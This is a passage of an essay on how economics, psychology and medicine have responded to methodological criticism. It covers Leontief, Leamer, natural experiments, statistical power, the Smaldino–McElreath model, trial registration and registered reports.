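Researchers can sensibly wait to adopt a new method even when they find the case for it convincing. Suppose one in ten proposed replacements is an improvement, and researchers find the case for a new method convincing 80 per cent of the time if the method is better and 20 per cent of the time if it is worse. Out of 100 proposals, they will find 8 of the 10 good ones and 18 of the 90 bad ones convincing, so fewer than a third of the proposals that convince them are improvements.

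If a second team independently tests all 26 convincing proposals with the same error rates, about 6 good ones and 4 bad ones will pass. A proposal that passes is now more likely to be good than bad, so it is worth switching to if the gain justifies the retraining. The need to retrain can even do some good, because it discourages people from adopting every new method before anyone has checked it.

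Practitioners may also accept a criticism fully but keep their old method because they have no better one. A critic may prove that a method gives misleading results without offering a replacement. Thomas Kuhn, the historian whose account of scientific revolutions Akerlof and Michaillat follow, held that scientists reject one paradigm only when they accept another. A researcher with a deadline may reasonably use a flawed method, report its flaws and hope for something better.

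Several economists who spoke to Remapping Debate defended their profession. John Campbell of Harvard said that genuine change came when good new ideas replaced older ones, and that some fringe views would always fail to do so. John Siegfried of Vanderbilt asked who would decide which alternatives deserved a place in the curriculum. Gene Grossman of Princeton valued coherence in a discipline and compared equal treatment for rival schools to teaching flat-earth theories in science departments.

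The weak point in this defence is its appeal to the outcome of past competition. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, a false paradigm can win that competition and keep winning, so a theory's long survival is good evidence for it only if the field had tests that could have shown it to be false. Frederic Lee, an economist from outside the mainstream, made a related complaint. He argued that his colleagues' research, which uses archives and close observation of how organisations work, will always look inferior to people who judge research by its mathematical models. Lee had an obvious interest in saying so, but referees who apply the old standard would provoke the same complaint in the threshold model.

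Practitioners who have sound reasons to resist a criticism treat new evidence differently from those who are protecting themselves. Someone who is waiting for better evidence should welcome a fair test and change if the old method loses. Many breast-cancer surgeons fought the trial itself, and the editor of the American Cancer Society's journal compared choosing a patient's treatment through such trials to "scientific Russian roulette". Someone who resists a new idea because new ideas have a poor record should also know roughly what the idea is. Grossman admitted he wasn't sure he understood what the rival schools of economics amounted to. He could still reasonably bet against them, but he couldn't claim to have examined them and found them worse.

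## Economics and its critics from within

Some of the harshest attacks on economics have come from people whom economists had honoured or chosen as leaders. These critics had tenure, prizes and access to the best journals, so they ran few of the risks that keep junior researchers quiet. Most got a respectful hearing but changed little. However, one complaint, about how economists draw conclusions from data, preceded a large change in everyday research, and some economists think the change answered it.

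### Leontief and the missing facts

Wassily Leontief used his presidential address to the American Economic Association in December 1970 to complain that few facts supported economic theory. He thought that his colleagues were refining mathematical models whose assumptions nobody had checked, and that clever statistics could not make up for missing observations. He wanted them to collect data. Carret (2022), in *Understanding the bitterness of Wassily Leontief*, traces the complaint to the 1930s, when Leontief was already writing about the "empty boxes of economic theory".

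Few critics have been better placed than Leontief, who had been president of the Econometric Society, had taught at Harvard since 1932 and would win the Nobel prize in 1973. He also had a working alternative, input–output analysis, which starts from a table of what each industry buys from every other. Dividing each of an industry's purchases by its output gives the amount of that input it needs per unit of output.

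Suppose a unit of steel takes 0.4 units of electricity to make, and a unit of electricity takes 0.1 units of steel. If foreign customers order 96 more units of steel, the steelworks must make 100. They need 40 more units of electricity to do so, and the power stations need the other 4 units of steel to generate it. For a whole economy, if x is the list of outputs, a the table of input requirements and d what final buyers want, then

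x = ax + d, which gives x = (I − a)⁻¹d,

where I is the identity matrix. With this equation Leontief could estimate how a change in demand for one product would affect output and jobs everywhere else.

Governments, companies and international organisations took up Leontief's method, but academic economists mostly rejected it. One objection was that the model assumes an industry always uses its inputs in the same proportions, whereas standard theory holds that firms switch between inputs as prices change. Leontief responded by asking a colleague whether railways could really substitute workers for fuel. Leonid Hurwicz, a leading theorist, also doubted that anyone could analyse an economy successfully while ignoring how people decide what to produce and build. Because the two sides exchanged arguments, the dispute meets at least part of Helen Longino's condition of uptake, even though Leontief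 lost. Carret adds that government demand for Leontief's tables kept him supplied with money and recognition, which let him stay at odds with his profession for decades.

Economic Sociology's *Academic Economics* (2022) reprints parts of a letter that Leontief sent to the journal Science in 1982. He wrote that economists filled their journals with formulas leading from arbitrary assumptions to precise but irrelevant conclusions, and that econometricians kept fitting new equations to the same data. He expected this to last as long as tenured professors in the leading departments controlled the training, promotion and research of their younger colleagues. He compared the professors' methods to those the Marines used on recruits at Parris Island.

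Economists now use more data. In an article for The American Prospect, Kuttner (2023) quotes a 2019 essay by Dani Rodrik, Suresh Naidu and Gabriel Zucman, who put the share of publications using data above 60 per cent in five fields, including labour economics and macroeconomics. It is hard to count this as a victory for Leontief, because much of the new research relies on the statistical inference he scorned and the change came decades after his speech. His address was certainly acknowledged, which is the first of the four steps of effect, but nothing here shows that it got further.

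### What Leamer attacked

Edward Leamer of the University of California, Los Angeles, was more worried about how economists used the data they already had. He was an econometrician, an economist who uses statistics to measure economic relationships, and his colleagues liked to picture themselves as agricultural scientists who spread fertiliser on randomly chosen plots and compare the harvests. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) compared them to a farmer who notices that crops grow better under trees where birds roost, and concludes that bird droppings raise yields. Another farmer uses the same data to argue that shade is the cause. Both explanations fit the data, and the farmers' audience ends up arguing about whether the first farmer should be promoted.

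Leamer's best-known charge was that economists searched for results they liked. An economist who wants to know whether more police reduce crime has to decide which other influences to include in the equation, which years to cover and what shape the relationship might have. Leamer said that researchers tried many combinations, perhaps thousands, and published the one or few they liked. He accepted that many did this with good intentions, but the usual measures of uncertainty assume that the researcher did not search.

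If a researcher runs twenty independent analyses of something that has no effect, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Analyses of a single dataset overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but readers cannot work it out because they see only the analysis she chose.

Leamer also argued that economists put too much faith in large samples. He imagined a room of volunteers measuring a coin with rulers and getting an average of 1.325 millimetres, with a standard error of 0.013. Filling three more rooms with volunteers would halve the standard error but wouldn't correct any fault in the rulers. Leamer wrote the total variance as S + M, where S comes from sampling and shrinks as the sample grows, and M comes from faults in the method and doesn't. If the rulers could easily be out by 0.05 millimetres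 (an invented figure), quadrupling the number of volunteers would only reduce the overall uncertainty from 0.052 to 0.050 millimetres. The researcher has to judge the size of M herself, because the data contain no information about it.

The remedy most people associate with Leamer is sensitivity analysis. According to The Incidental Economist's *Leamer's EconTalk Interview*, he proposed that economists check how much their results change when they vary the model. He also urged them to look for different kinds of evidence with unrelated faults, since averaging two such studies halves M. He noted that some economists were already turning to experiments, such as an income-support trial in Seattle and Denver.

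Other economists praised the article but continued to work much as before. *What will take the con out of econometrics?* (1985), published in the same journal two years later, conceded that applied econometrics was not in robust health and called Leamer's analysis of its problems entertaining and perceptive. Quotes Journal (2009) reproduces Leamer's complaint that "hardly anyone takes anyone else's data analyses seriously". A writer for Econlib (2007) called the article the best-known critique of how economists handle data, but thought the profession still had not taken it to heart.

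### The spread of natural experiments

By 2007, however, many economists had changed how they used data, though not in the way Leamer is best known for proposing. They had begun to look for natural experiments, events that happen to affect one group of people but not a similar one.

The best-known example is David Card and Alan Krueger's study of the minimum wage. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. According to Kuttner, Card and Krueger followed 410 fast-food restaurants on both sides of the border and found no sign that the increase had reduced employment, contrary to what standard theory predicted. The study appeared in the American Economic Review, one of the profession's leading journals.

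The method compares changes. If employment rises by one worker per restaurant in New Jersey and by two in Pennsylvania over the same months, the estimated effect of the wage increase is a loss of one worker per restaurant, even though employment in New Jersey rose. The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the wage increase, employment would have changed by the same amount in both states. The assumption may be false, but a critic can see it and look for evidence against it. The weak point is much harder to find in an equation that has thirty control variables and that the author picked from hundreds of versions.

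A related technique, instrumental variables, uses something close to chance to isolate the effect of a choice. If a popular school admits pupils by lottery, a researcher can use the draw to estimate the school's effect on those who attend, because winners and losers should otherwise be alike on average.

Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued in 2010 that such methods amounted to a "credibility revolution". According to The Incidental Economist's summary, they claimed that closer attention to research design had dramatically increased the credibility of empirical work in microeconomics, the study of individual people, firms and markets. They agreed with Leamer about the problem but not necessarily about the remedy. In their subtitle, they answered his complaint by claiming that better research design "is taking the con out of econometrics". They were not neutral judges, since both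 used these methods, and Angrist later shared a Nobel prize with Card for work on natural experiments.

Leamer was not fully persuaded. Mises Institute's *Edward Leamer* lists his reply, "Tantalus on the Road to Asymptopia", whose title suggests a goal forever out of reach. Conversable Economist (2024) recommends the four-paper symposium of spring 2010 as a starting point for reading about how economists have tried to meet his challenge. In his 1983 article, Leamer had already objected to relying too much on experiments. He argued that even a randomised experiment has some bias, so it differs from other evidence only in degree. A researcher using a natural experiment must also make choices, such as which states to compare and for how long, and may try several before she finds a result she likes.

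Even so, this is a clear case of changed practice. Card told Kuttner that the leading journals now publish many more highly empirical papers, and Kuttner reports that labour and development economics have become far more data-driven, while other fields remain formal. But Luigi Zingales of the University of Chicago told Kuttner that the core of the profession had not shifted much. Kuttner adds that the new thinking has not reached the models policymakers rely on, citing the Congressional Budget Office, which still forecasts job losses from minimum wage increases. However, one comparison of two states can't show what a national increase would do, so the forecasts are weak evidence that officials have ignored the research.

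It is harder to say how much of the change Leamer caused. He described the problem so memorably that reformers used his words to explain what they were doing. But Card and Krueger could have thought of comparing two states without reading him, and their study did not become famous for sensitivity analysis, the remedy Leamer proposed.

### Do published corrections correct anything?

A better research design can still produce a wrong answer, so economists also need to check one another's results. The American Economic Association has made this easier. It began requiring authors to share their data in 2005, and in 2018 it appointed a data editor to enforce the rule (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer 2023, *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*). For every accepted paper, the data editor checks that the data and code are complete and that running the code produces the published results.

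The rule has force because it applies to everyone and someone checks compliance. But the check would not catch the search that Leamer complained about, since an author who tried 200 equations and reported one can submit flawless code for that one. Ankel-Peters and colleagues also doubt that the check would have found the deeper coding errors that some critics later uncovered. The rule may mainly help those critics, who no longer have to plead for the data. One critic told the researchers that the authors being criticised would not share their data, and that unpacking their many errors could begin only after the data came out.

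The American Economic Review has long printed such criticism as comments on its own articles. Comments made up more than 10 per cent of its papers in the 1980s and into the 1990s, but only 2 to 3 per cent in recent years. All the editors since 1985 said the policy had not changed. One of them, Orley Ashenfelter, suspected that comments earned fewer "points" towards tenure than other publications. Another, Robert Moffitt, thought people preferred to write a new paper criticising the old one, because a comment could lead to months of argument with the original authors. In a companion review, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer found that replications meant to police other people's work were rare across the leading economics journals.

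To see whether the comments had any effect, Ankel-Peters and colleagues examined all 56 that the journal published between 2010 and 2020. These concerned 53 articles, and the original authors replied to 37 of the comments. The researchers counted citations on Google Scholar, reasoning that if economics corrected itself, people would usually cite the comment alongside the article, or cite the article much less.

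After a comment appeared, other researchers cited the original article 74 times a year on average and the comment 7 times. The average ratio of comment citations to article citations was 14 per cent, and no comment got above 40 per cent. In 46 of the 56 cases the article had more citations a year after the comment than before. The original authors were no more likely than other researchers to cite the comments. Of the 190 later papers in which they cited their own criticised articles, only 22 mentioned the comment.

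Status may explain part of this. On average, the original authors were about fifteen years past their doctorates and had published six papers in the top five journals, while the commenters were nine years past theirs and had published one or two. But in the 15 debates where the commenters ranked higher on at least one measure of prestige, the ratio was still only 22 per cent.

Citations are an imperfect measure of correction. An economist may cite an article for its data, or because it was the first to ask a question, without relying on the disputed result. Software classified 94 per cent of the citations as mentioning the article without supporting or disputing it. A field can also correct itself by quietly dropping a bad idea. Four of the ten articles that drew a comment within two years had few citations afterwards, and Ankel-Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the comment may have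 worked in such cases. Even where citations rose, they might have risen more without the comment. But when the researchers compared the 20 most cited articles with others from the same issues, they found similar citation trends.

The commenter may also be wrong. Ankel-Peters and colleagues surveyed the authors on both sides, and 57 per cent of those they contacted replied. The two sides disagreed sharply about how much of the original contribution survived, and the researchers admit that they often found the debates confusing. A reader who ignores an inconclusive comment has not necessarily failed to correct anything. But the ratios stayed low when the researchers looked only at comments they thought people should always or sometimes cite, and even at those where the original authors agreed. That is hard to explain innocently. A scholar who relies on an article should at least tell readers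 about a serious published objection to it.

Economists received this criticism well. *Economic Inquiry* published the final version of *Is economics self-correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2025), and its editors chose it as their best article of the year (WEAI, *2025 Best EI Article Award Announced*). The study also had a small practical effect. After seeing an earlier draft, the editor of the *American Economic Review* told the researchers that the journal would now link to new comments from the original article's web page. This makes comments easier to find, though researchers still decide whether to cite them.

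### Macroeconomics before and after the crisis

Natural experiments have helped less in macroeconomics, the study of whole economies. Its critics have focused on how macroeconomists build models and how they treat people who object.

Paul Romer, who won a Nobel prize in 2018 for his work on economic growth, attacked both. In 2015 he coined the word "mathiness" for mathematics that looks rigorous but is only loosely connected to the claims it is meant to support, and he accused several eminent growth theorists of it by name. The following year he turned to macroeconomics. Lari (2024), in *The problems of macroeconomics as institutional problems*, quotes his complaint about the "price associated with open disagreement" with the field's most admired figures. Romer thought macroeconomists treated public criticism of a revered colleague as a serious breach of honour, and he wanted them to put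 the facts before such loyalties. He was asking for different behaviour and did not offer a new kind of model that a younger colleague could learn, so it is difficult to tell from later research whether anyone took his advice.

Lari, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, argues that Romer's complaint is part of a wider failure. Before the 2008 financial crisis, most macroeconomists used dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. These derive the behaviour of an economy from the choices of forward-looking households and firms, and economists use them to study how it responds to random shocks. Most versions left out the financial sector, including banks. Lari asks why criticism of these models received little attention until the crisis, and judges the field by Longino's conditions for effective criticism.

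He thinks macroeconomists had poor incentives to develop alternatives. The British economist Simon Wren-Lewis reports that a public funder stopped paying for an older type of model, which stayed closer to the data, because it did not lead to publications in the top journals. David Colander told Congress that when he pressed macroeconomists over drinks about why they used DSGE models, they said they believed funders wanted such models.

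Lari also finds that macroeconomists respond badly to criticism of their basic assumptions. In 1992 Alan Kirman attacked the assumption that all households can be treated as one "representative" household. His article appeared in a prominent journal, but economists who made the assumption hardly ever cited it. V. V. Chari told Congress in 2010 that any interesting and coherent story could be told in a DSGE model, and added, "If you cannot, your story is incoherent." If macroeconomists accept that standard, a critic who rejects the models can't make a case they would consider coherent.

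Lari applies Longino's remaining conditions to economics as a whole, where power is unusually concentrated. The top five departments supply 72 per cent of the elected members of the American Economic Association's council, compared with 12 per cent in the equivalent association for political science and 20 per cent in sociology. Authors in three American postal districts account for over 40 per cent of the articles in the top five economics journals, compared with 5 to 15 per cent in five other disciplines.

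Defenders of macroeconomics reply that it did change. They point out that economists have since built models that include a financial sector and developed other kinds of model for jobs that DSGE models do badly. Ben Bernanke, Federal Reserve chairman during the crisis, argued that academic economics was still in good shape, and that banks' risk management and government regulation had failed. Lari himself accepts that modellers fixed many of the faults and that macroeconomists have discussed their methods more openly since 2008.

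Adding a missing financial sector is a real response to criticism, but Kevin Hoover, a historian of economics, says that the modellers made incremental improvements and left the core of the model untouched. Adding banks was the right repair if the models mainly lacked banks. But if the critics are right that the whole approach is unsuitable, macroeconomists have rejected the criticism, and Lari and Hoover think they have seldom defended that choice properly. Kirman had published his objection sixteen years before the crisis, which suggests that the crisis did more than the critics to bring about the repairs.

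Lari partly concedes a weakness in his explanation when he says it is hard to know what would have happened under different institutions. Much of his evidence about incentives comes from critics of DSGE models, who may overstate how badly the field treated them. More importantly, the use of natural experiments spread while the same powerful departments and journals dominated the profession. Concentrated power did not stop that reform and may have helped it, because a few editors could make the new methods respectable. Colander expects macroeconomics to change similarly, when a fashionable member of its inner circle leads the change.

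### Why economists took up natural experiments

One likely reason they succeeded is that natural experiments gave economists a usable substitute. A sensitivity analysis could show a researcher that her result was fragile, but not give her a better one. Card and Krueger showed her a different study she could do. Leontief also offered a usable substitute, but academic economists did not want it, so being usable was not enough to make a method acceptable to referees.

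Natural experiments did better with referees because they produced publishable results. An honest sensitivity analysis can make a paper harder to publish by showing how much the answer depends on the author's choices. A natural experiment gives a single comparison that readers can grasp quickly, and sometimes a surprising answer. Natural experiments probably also benefited from what George Akerlof, as Lari recounts, criticizes as economists' "hardness bias", an exaggerated preference for methods that yield precise numbers. They lowered the threshold for switching methods by raising the reward for a paper that used the new one, so fewer referees had to be convinced before switching was worthwhile.

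Cheaper data and computing must have helped too, and Kuttner gives computers much of the credit for the return to empirical work. But they also made it easier to run a thousand equations and pick the best, so they can explain why more economists use data but not why those economists chose designs that limit such searching.

Younger economists may have spread natural experiments faster because they had less invested in the old methods, but they probably did not start the change by themselves. Barry Eichengreen, an economic historian at Berkeley, told Kuttner that young scholars in the top departments learn to show off their skill with models to win publication and tenure, and can take more risks when they are older. If so, most of them would have taken up natural experiments only after editors and hiring committees began to reward such work.

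Macroeconomics offers a rough comparison. Macroeconomists had the same computers, recruited from the same graduate schools and also needed to publish, but they can rarely find two similar countries of which only one changed its policy. Leamer noted in 1983 that economists had data on 2,000 macroeconomic variables but fewer than thirty annual observations to distinguish their effects. Macroeconomists may therefore have changed their methods less mainly because they lacked a good substitute. The comparison is not decisive, because macroeconomists also work for different customers, such as central banks, which need forecasts for the whole economy and cannot wait for a natural experiment.

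## Statistics, psychology and medicine

It is hard to tell how far economists have stopped searching for results they like, because nobody counted how often they did it before Edward Leamer complained. Psychologists have better records of one of their own faults, low statistical power, which means that a study has little chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Critics have repeatedly estimated the power of published studies since the early 1960s, so anyone can check whether the criticism raised it.

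### Fifty years of low power

Suppose a reading programme raises children's IQ scores by 7.5 points on average. A researcher compares 30 children who took the programme with 30 who did not. Scores vary a lot from child to child, so the second group may happen to contain enough bright children to hide the difference. *Things I Have Learned (So Far)* (Cohen, 1990) puts the chance of a statistically significant result in a study like this at 47 per cent. The researcher would need 64 children in each group to raise that chance to 80 per cent, or 393 in each if the programme raised scores by only 3 points (Cohen, 1992, *A Power Primer*).

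Jacob Cohen, a psychologist at New York University, had learned as a graduate student that 30 people per group was the proper number. A fellow student used 20, which gave him a 33 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, such as the 7.5 points in the example. The student found nothing significant and took this as refuting a branch of psychoanalytic theory.

In 1962 Cohen published a survey of the studies in the 1960 volume of the *Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology*. Their mean power to detect a medium-sized effect was 48 per cent, and the median was 46. He blamed the difficult mathematics, so in 1969 he published a handbook for readers who had taken only an introductory statistics course. Other researchers cited the handbook 4 times in 1971 and 214 times in 1987.

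Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer re-examined the same journal, by then renamed, in *Do studies of statistical power have an effect* (1989) and found that median power had fallen from 46 per cent in 1960 to 37 per cent in 1984. They attributed the fall to researchers using stricter significance thresholds when running several tests, so it doesn't show that samples had shrunk. But only 2 of the 64 experiments mentioned power, and none estimated it. Some researchers had predicted no effect and treated a non-significant result as confirmation, although their median chance of detecting a medium-sized effect was 25 per cent.

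*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) collected 44 reviews of power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. Mean power was 24 per cent, with no upward trend. This figure is for small effects, like the 3 points in the example, so it does not mean that power had halved since Cohen's survey. *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power* (2017), which is more closely comparable, covered 3,801 recent papers in psychology and cognitive neuroscience. Median power for medium-sized effects was 44 per cent, almost the same as in 1960.

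By 1990 textbooks covered statistical power, computer programs calculated it, and Cohen had heard that some major funders required a power analysis in every grant application. One funder reportedly kept his handbook in every office. Yet published articles still showed little sign of his criticism. Cohen found the "passive acceptance" of this by editors and reviewers even more puzzling than the researchers' behaviour. He consoled himself that change takes time, since the now-standard *t* test had needed about forty years to get into psychology textbooks.

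### How bad methods spread among honest people

Cohen's handbook made it easy to work out how many participants a study needed, but the number was often more than researchers could easily recruit. Suppose a psychologist can find about 128 people. She can run one study with 64 per group, or two studies of different ideas with about 30 per group. If the effects are real and medium-sized, she will get an average of 0.8 significant results from the single study and 0.94 from the pair. If journals prefer significant results, she can therefore expect more publishable results from the two weaker studies.

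Smaldino and McElreath argued that poor methods can spread even if nobody makes this calculation. They built a model of 100 laboratories, each with a chance W of detecting a true effect and a level of effort e, from 1 to 100, that it puts into avoiding false ones. Careful work takes time, so in each period a laboratory starts a study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e,

and a study of a false idea produces a positive result with probability

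α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

One new idea in ten is true. Laboratories can publish every positive result from a new idea and none of the negative ones. With W at 0.8, the formulas give the following results for two levels of effort.

| | Careful laboratory (e = 75) | Hasty laboratory (e = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| New studies in 100 periods | 62.5 | 76.5 |
| Chance of a false positive | 5% | 20% |
| Publishable results in 100 periods | 7.8 | 19.9 |
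| Share of those results that are false | 36% | 69% |

The hasty laboratory publishes two and a half times as much, and most of what it publishes is wrong.

At the end of each period, the simulation draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten and copies the one that has earned the most from its publications. The new laboratory keeps the original's methods with occasional small changes, much as a student takes her supervisor's habits to her first job. Hasty laboratories are copied more often, so average effort falls, even though every laboratory starts out careful (e = 75) and no scientist in the model cheats or decides to lower standards. If a critic persuaded a whole field to be careful, its standards would therefore decline again.

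Replication did not stop effort from collapsing in Smaldino and McElreath's model. They made every replication publishable, for half the credit of a new finding, and when a replication failed, the original laboratory lost 100 times the credit it had earned for the finding. When they fixed replications at half of all studies, effort fell more slowly but still eventually reached its minimum. With enough replication, careful laboratories can earn more credit on average than hasty ones. But the laboratories with the most credit are hasty ones whose errors nobody happened to expose, and new laboratories mostly copy the laboratories with the most credit.

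This result depends on how strongly a field rewards its most successful researchers. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged that many hiring committees try to judge quality, which could be enough to keep standards up. Their model also fits the power surveys only loosely. Its W describes a laboratory's overall way of reaching a positive conclusion, and when they let W vary, it rose until laboratories confirmed every idea they tested, whereas statistical power in real studies stayed low. *The natural selection of good science* (2020) uses a later version of the model in which statistical power depends on both a laboratory's techniques and its effort, which is closer to how researchers use the term.

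In the threshold model of why practitioners keep old methods, a critic fails because he has convinced too few referees. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a critic could fail even after convincing everyone, because careful laboratories would publish less and train fewer successors than careless ones. Smaldino and McElreath concluded that more guidelines would not help much unless institutions also changed what they reward.

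### Registering trials in medicine

Medical journals and the American government changed the rules for clinical trials. Researchers testing a heart drug may record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and the width of arteries. If they can choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they have several chances to report a success. Trial registration is meant to prevent this by having researchers enter the trial in a public database and name its primary outcome before they know the results. A 1997 American law created such a database, ClinicalTrials.gov, and leading medical journals have required registration since 2005. Researchers who think the rule is pointless still have to follow it to publish in those journals.

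*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the American National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8 per cent) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

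The best evidence that registration mattered is that in 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the one they had named as primary. If they had been free to present that measure as the main test, almost half of the later trials could have reported a success, which is close to the old rate.

However, the timing fits poorly. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, 13 of the 25 later trials appeared before 2005, so the journals' rule cannot explain those results. Funding for 12 of the 25 began before the 1997 law, when researchers had no such database to use. They may have registered partway through or fixed the primary outcome in an unpublished plan, but the comparison does not cleanly separate trials that declared their outcomes at the start from trials that did not.

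Around 2000, the institute also became much more involved in designing and running trials, and ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. Companies were also getting fewer new heart drugs approved. Kaplan and Irvin doubted that a shortage of good drugs was the reason, because regulators had already approved all the treatments tested. They also ruled out tougher comparisons as the reason, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. But they said their design could not show that registration caused the change.

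A second set of trials suggests that registration alone would not push the success rate as low as 8 per cent. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases be Improved?* (2011) counted 83 registered trials with known results. Of the industry-funded trials, 55 per cent met their main goal, compared with 25 per cent of the rest. Some of these trials only had to show that a treatment was no worse than the alternative, which is an easier target. Companies may also choose to test the treatments most likely to succeed.

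Researchers were slower to publish their results in the registry than to register. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* (2022) found results for 36 per cent of completed trials from 2007, when the registry opened a results database, and for only 9 to 25 per cent in earlier years. The median wait for results then fell from 29 months in 2007 to 10 months in 2020. Leading journals now publish many trials that find no benefit. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (2026) looked at 35 fertility trials in four of these journals, and 71 per cent of the trials found no significant effect on the primary outcome. The sample is small and comes from one specialty, and it cannot show whether those journals once rejected such trials.

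### Accepting a study before its results exist

Registration makes it harder to disguise a disappointing result, but researchers may still be unable to publish it, or not bother to try. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98 per cent of positive antidepressant trials get published, compared with 48 per cent of negative ones.

A registered report deals with this by moving the journal's decision to before any data are collected. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis, and referees can ask for changes, such as a larger sample, while there is still time to make them. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the results however they turn out, so researchers have much less to gain from searching the data for a significant result.

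The format was available to mainstream psychologists decades before they adopted it. In *Registered reports*, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) trace an early version to Martin Johnson, who introduced it in the mid-1970s at the *European Journal of Parapsychology*. They compared the two kinds of article the journal printed over seventeen years and found circumstantial evidence that early review had reduced questionable practices.

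Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens published the best-known comparison in 2021. They found positive results in 44 per cent of psychology's registered reports and 96 per cent of its standard articles. *Preregistration in practice* presents these figures alongside those from two other studies. In the first, 64 per cent of preregistered studies had positive results, compared with 79 per cent of studies that were not preregistered. In the second, the shares were 48 and 66 per cent. The smaller gaps are unsurprising, because both studies combined registered reports with ordinary preregistration, in which researchers record a plan but are not promised publication.

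Researchers choose which format to use, and this could explain part of the 52-percentage-point gap in success rates, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to the format. They may prefer a registered report when they are repeating someone else's experiment or testing a claim they doubt, because a negative answer is more likely and they want to be sure they can publish it. Those who volunteer for early review may also already be more careful than their colleagues.

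But the 96 per cent is suspicious even without a comparison. If every idea psychologists tested were true and every study had 80 per cent power, only 80 per cent of studies would succeed. At the power Cohen found in 1962, fewer than half would. Researchers or journals must have been leaving out many failures, or analysing the data until the failures disappeared. The registered reports look more believable, because if half the ideas were true, studies with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-positive rate would succeed 42.5 per cent of the time.

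### What changed in psychology after 2011

Psychologists had argued about these problems in the 1960s and mostly carried on as before. A 2011 article by Daryl Bem did the most to reopen the argument. It reported nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing future events, and it appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, one of the field's leading journals. According to *Study preregistration* (2026), this worried people who had no interest in the paranormal because Bem's methods resembled those of many mainstream studies. Anyone who rejected his conclusion had to wonder what else those methods had wrongly supported.

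Other teams repeated Bem's experiments and did not get his results. Smaldino and McElreath note that the journal then refused to print failed replications of studies it had published. Around the same time, the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel admitted that he had fabricated data. *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* (2025) counts both episodes among the events that set off rapid reform.

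Psychologists then began to retest large numbers of published studies. In 2015, 270 researchers published their attempt to repeat studies from 100 articles in three prominent journals, and *Can a Good Theory Be Built Using Bad Ingredients?* reports that only about a third of the attempts succeeded. These projects probably did more to change practice than the power surveys because they were harder to dismiss. Cohen had shown that the average study had low statistical power, but readers could assume that the studies they relied on were better than average. A failed replication cast doubt on a particular finding, often one taught to students.

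The critics had also become better organised. *Replication After Collins* (2025), an ethnography of psychologists who carry out replications, describes a reform movement that wants replication to be a routine part of research. Reformers wrote rules that editors could adopt instead of writing their own. *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices* (Vankelecom, Schacht and colleagues, 2025) reports that several American Psychological Association journals adopted guidelines on sharing data, registering plans and similar matters. More funders and publishers began to demand power analyses.

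Editors also became less willing to accept studies with low statistical power. The journal that had published Bem ran editorials on the need for large samples in three consecutive years, according to *Challenging the N-Heuristic* (2024), and editors and referees commonly began rejecting manuscripts because their samples were too small. An author who would once have done better by running two underpowered studies might now be unable to publish either.

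Some funders already required power analyses by 1990, yet journal articles had hardly changed, which suggests that pressure from funders was not enough while editors kept accepting the resulting papers. The editors' influence is harder to separate from that of the scandals and the reformers, because everything happened within a few years. Recruiting participants over the internet probably also made large samples cheaper. Cohen contributed indirectly. His method of calculating sample sizes was available when editors and funders wanted a rule to impose, although he had not persuaded the field to change.

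### Better paperwork and better research

Psychologists now report power analyses much more often, though most still do not. Vankelecom and colleagues checked 903 articles in 24 journals and found power analyses in 9.5 per cent of those from 2015–16 and 30 per cent of those from 2020–21. They judged this insufficient. Earlier surveys found lower rates, such as 2.9 per cent for 1990 to 2010.

A power analysis is only a paragraph in an article, and a researcher can choose optimistic assumptions that justify the sample she already has. The review *Preregistration in practice* covers one study which found that 72 per cent of preregistered studies explained their sample size, compared with 29 per cent of the others, but the studies with an explanation did not have larger samples. This looks like decoupling, since researchers adopted the reform's language without the larger samples it was supposed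 to bring.

Vankelecom and colleagues cite work by Fraley and others, who found that statistical power was inadequate, at around 50 per cent, in six of nine major social psychology journals in 2011. By 2019 only one of the nine still fell short. If those estimates are right, these journals largely fixed within eight years a fault that Cohen had pointed out half a century earlier. The improvement may not extend to other branches of psychology or less prominent journals.

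It is less certain that the findings themselves have become more reliable. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers assessed 29 registered reports and 57 standard articles on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and overall quality, and no lower for novelty or creativity. But their opinions of the papers are weaker evidence of reliability than repeating the experiments would be. Vankelecom and colleagues call the early evidence on registered reports promising but inconclusive. A stronger test would take random samples of studies from before and after the reforms and repeat both in the same way.

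The demand for large samples may be too crude. *Challenging the N-Heuristic* argues that effect size predicts whether a finding will replicate and that sample size does not. If so, an editor who rejects every small study will lose some sound ones about large effects. Sample size is easy to check, which helped editors enforce the new standard, but Smaldino and McElreath had warned that researchers learn to exploit any simple measure used to reward them. A psychologist who needs 500 participants might replace an hour in the laboratory with a five-minute online questionnaire.

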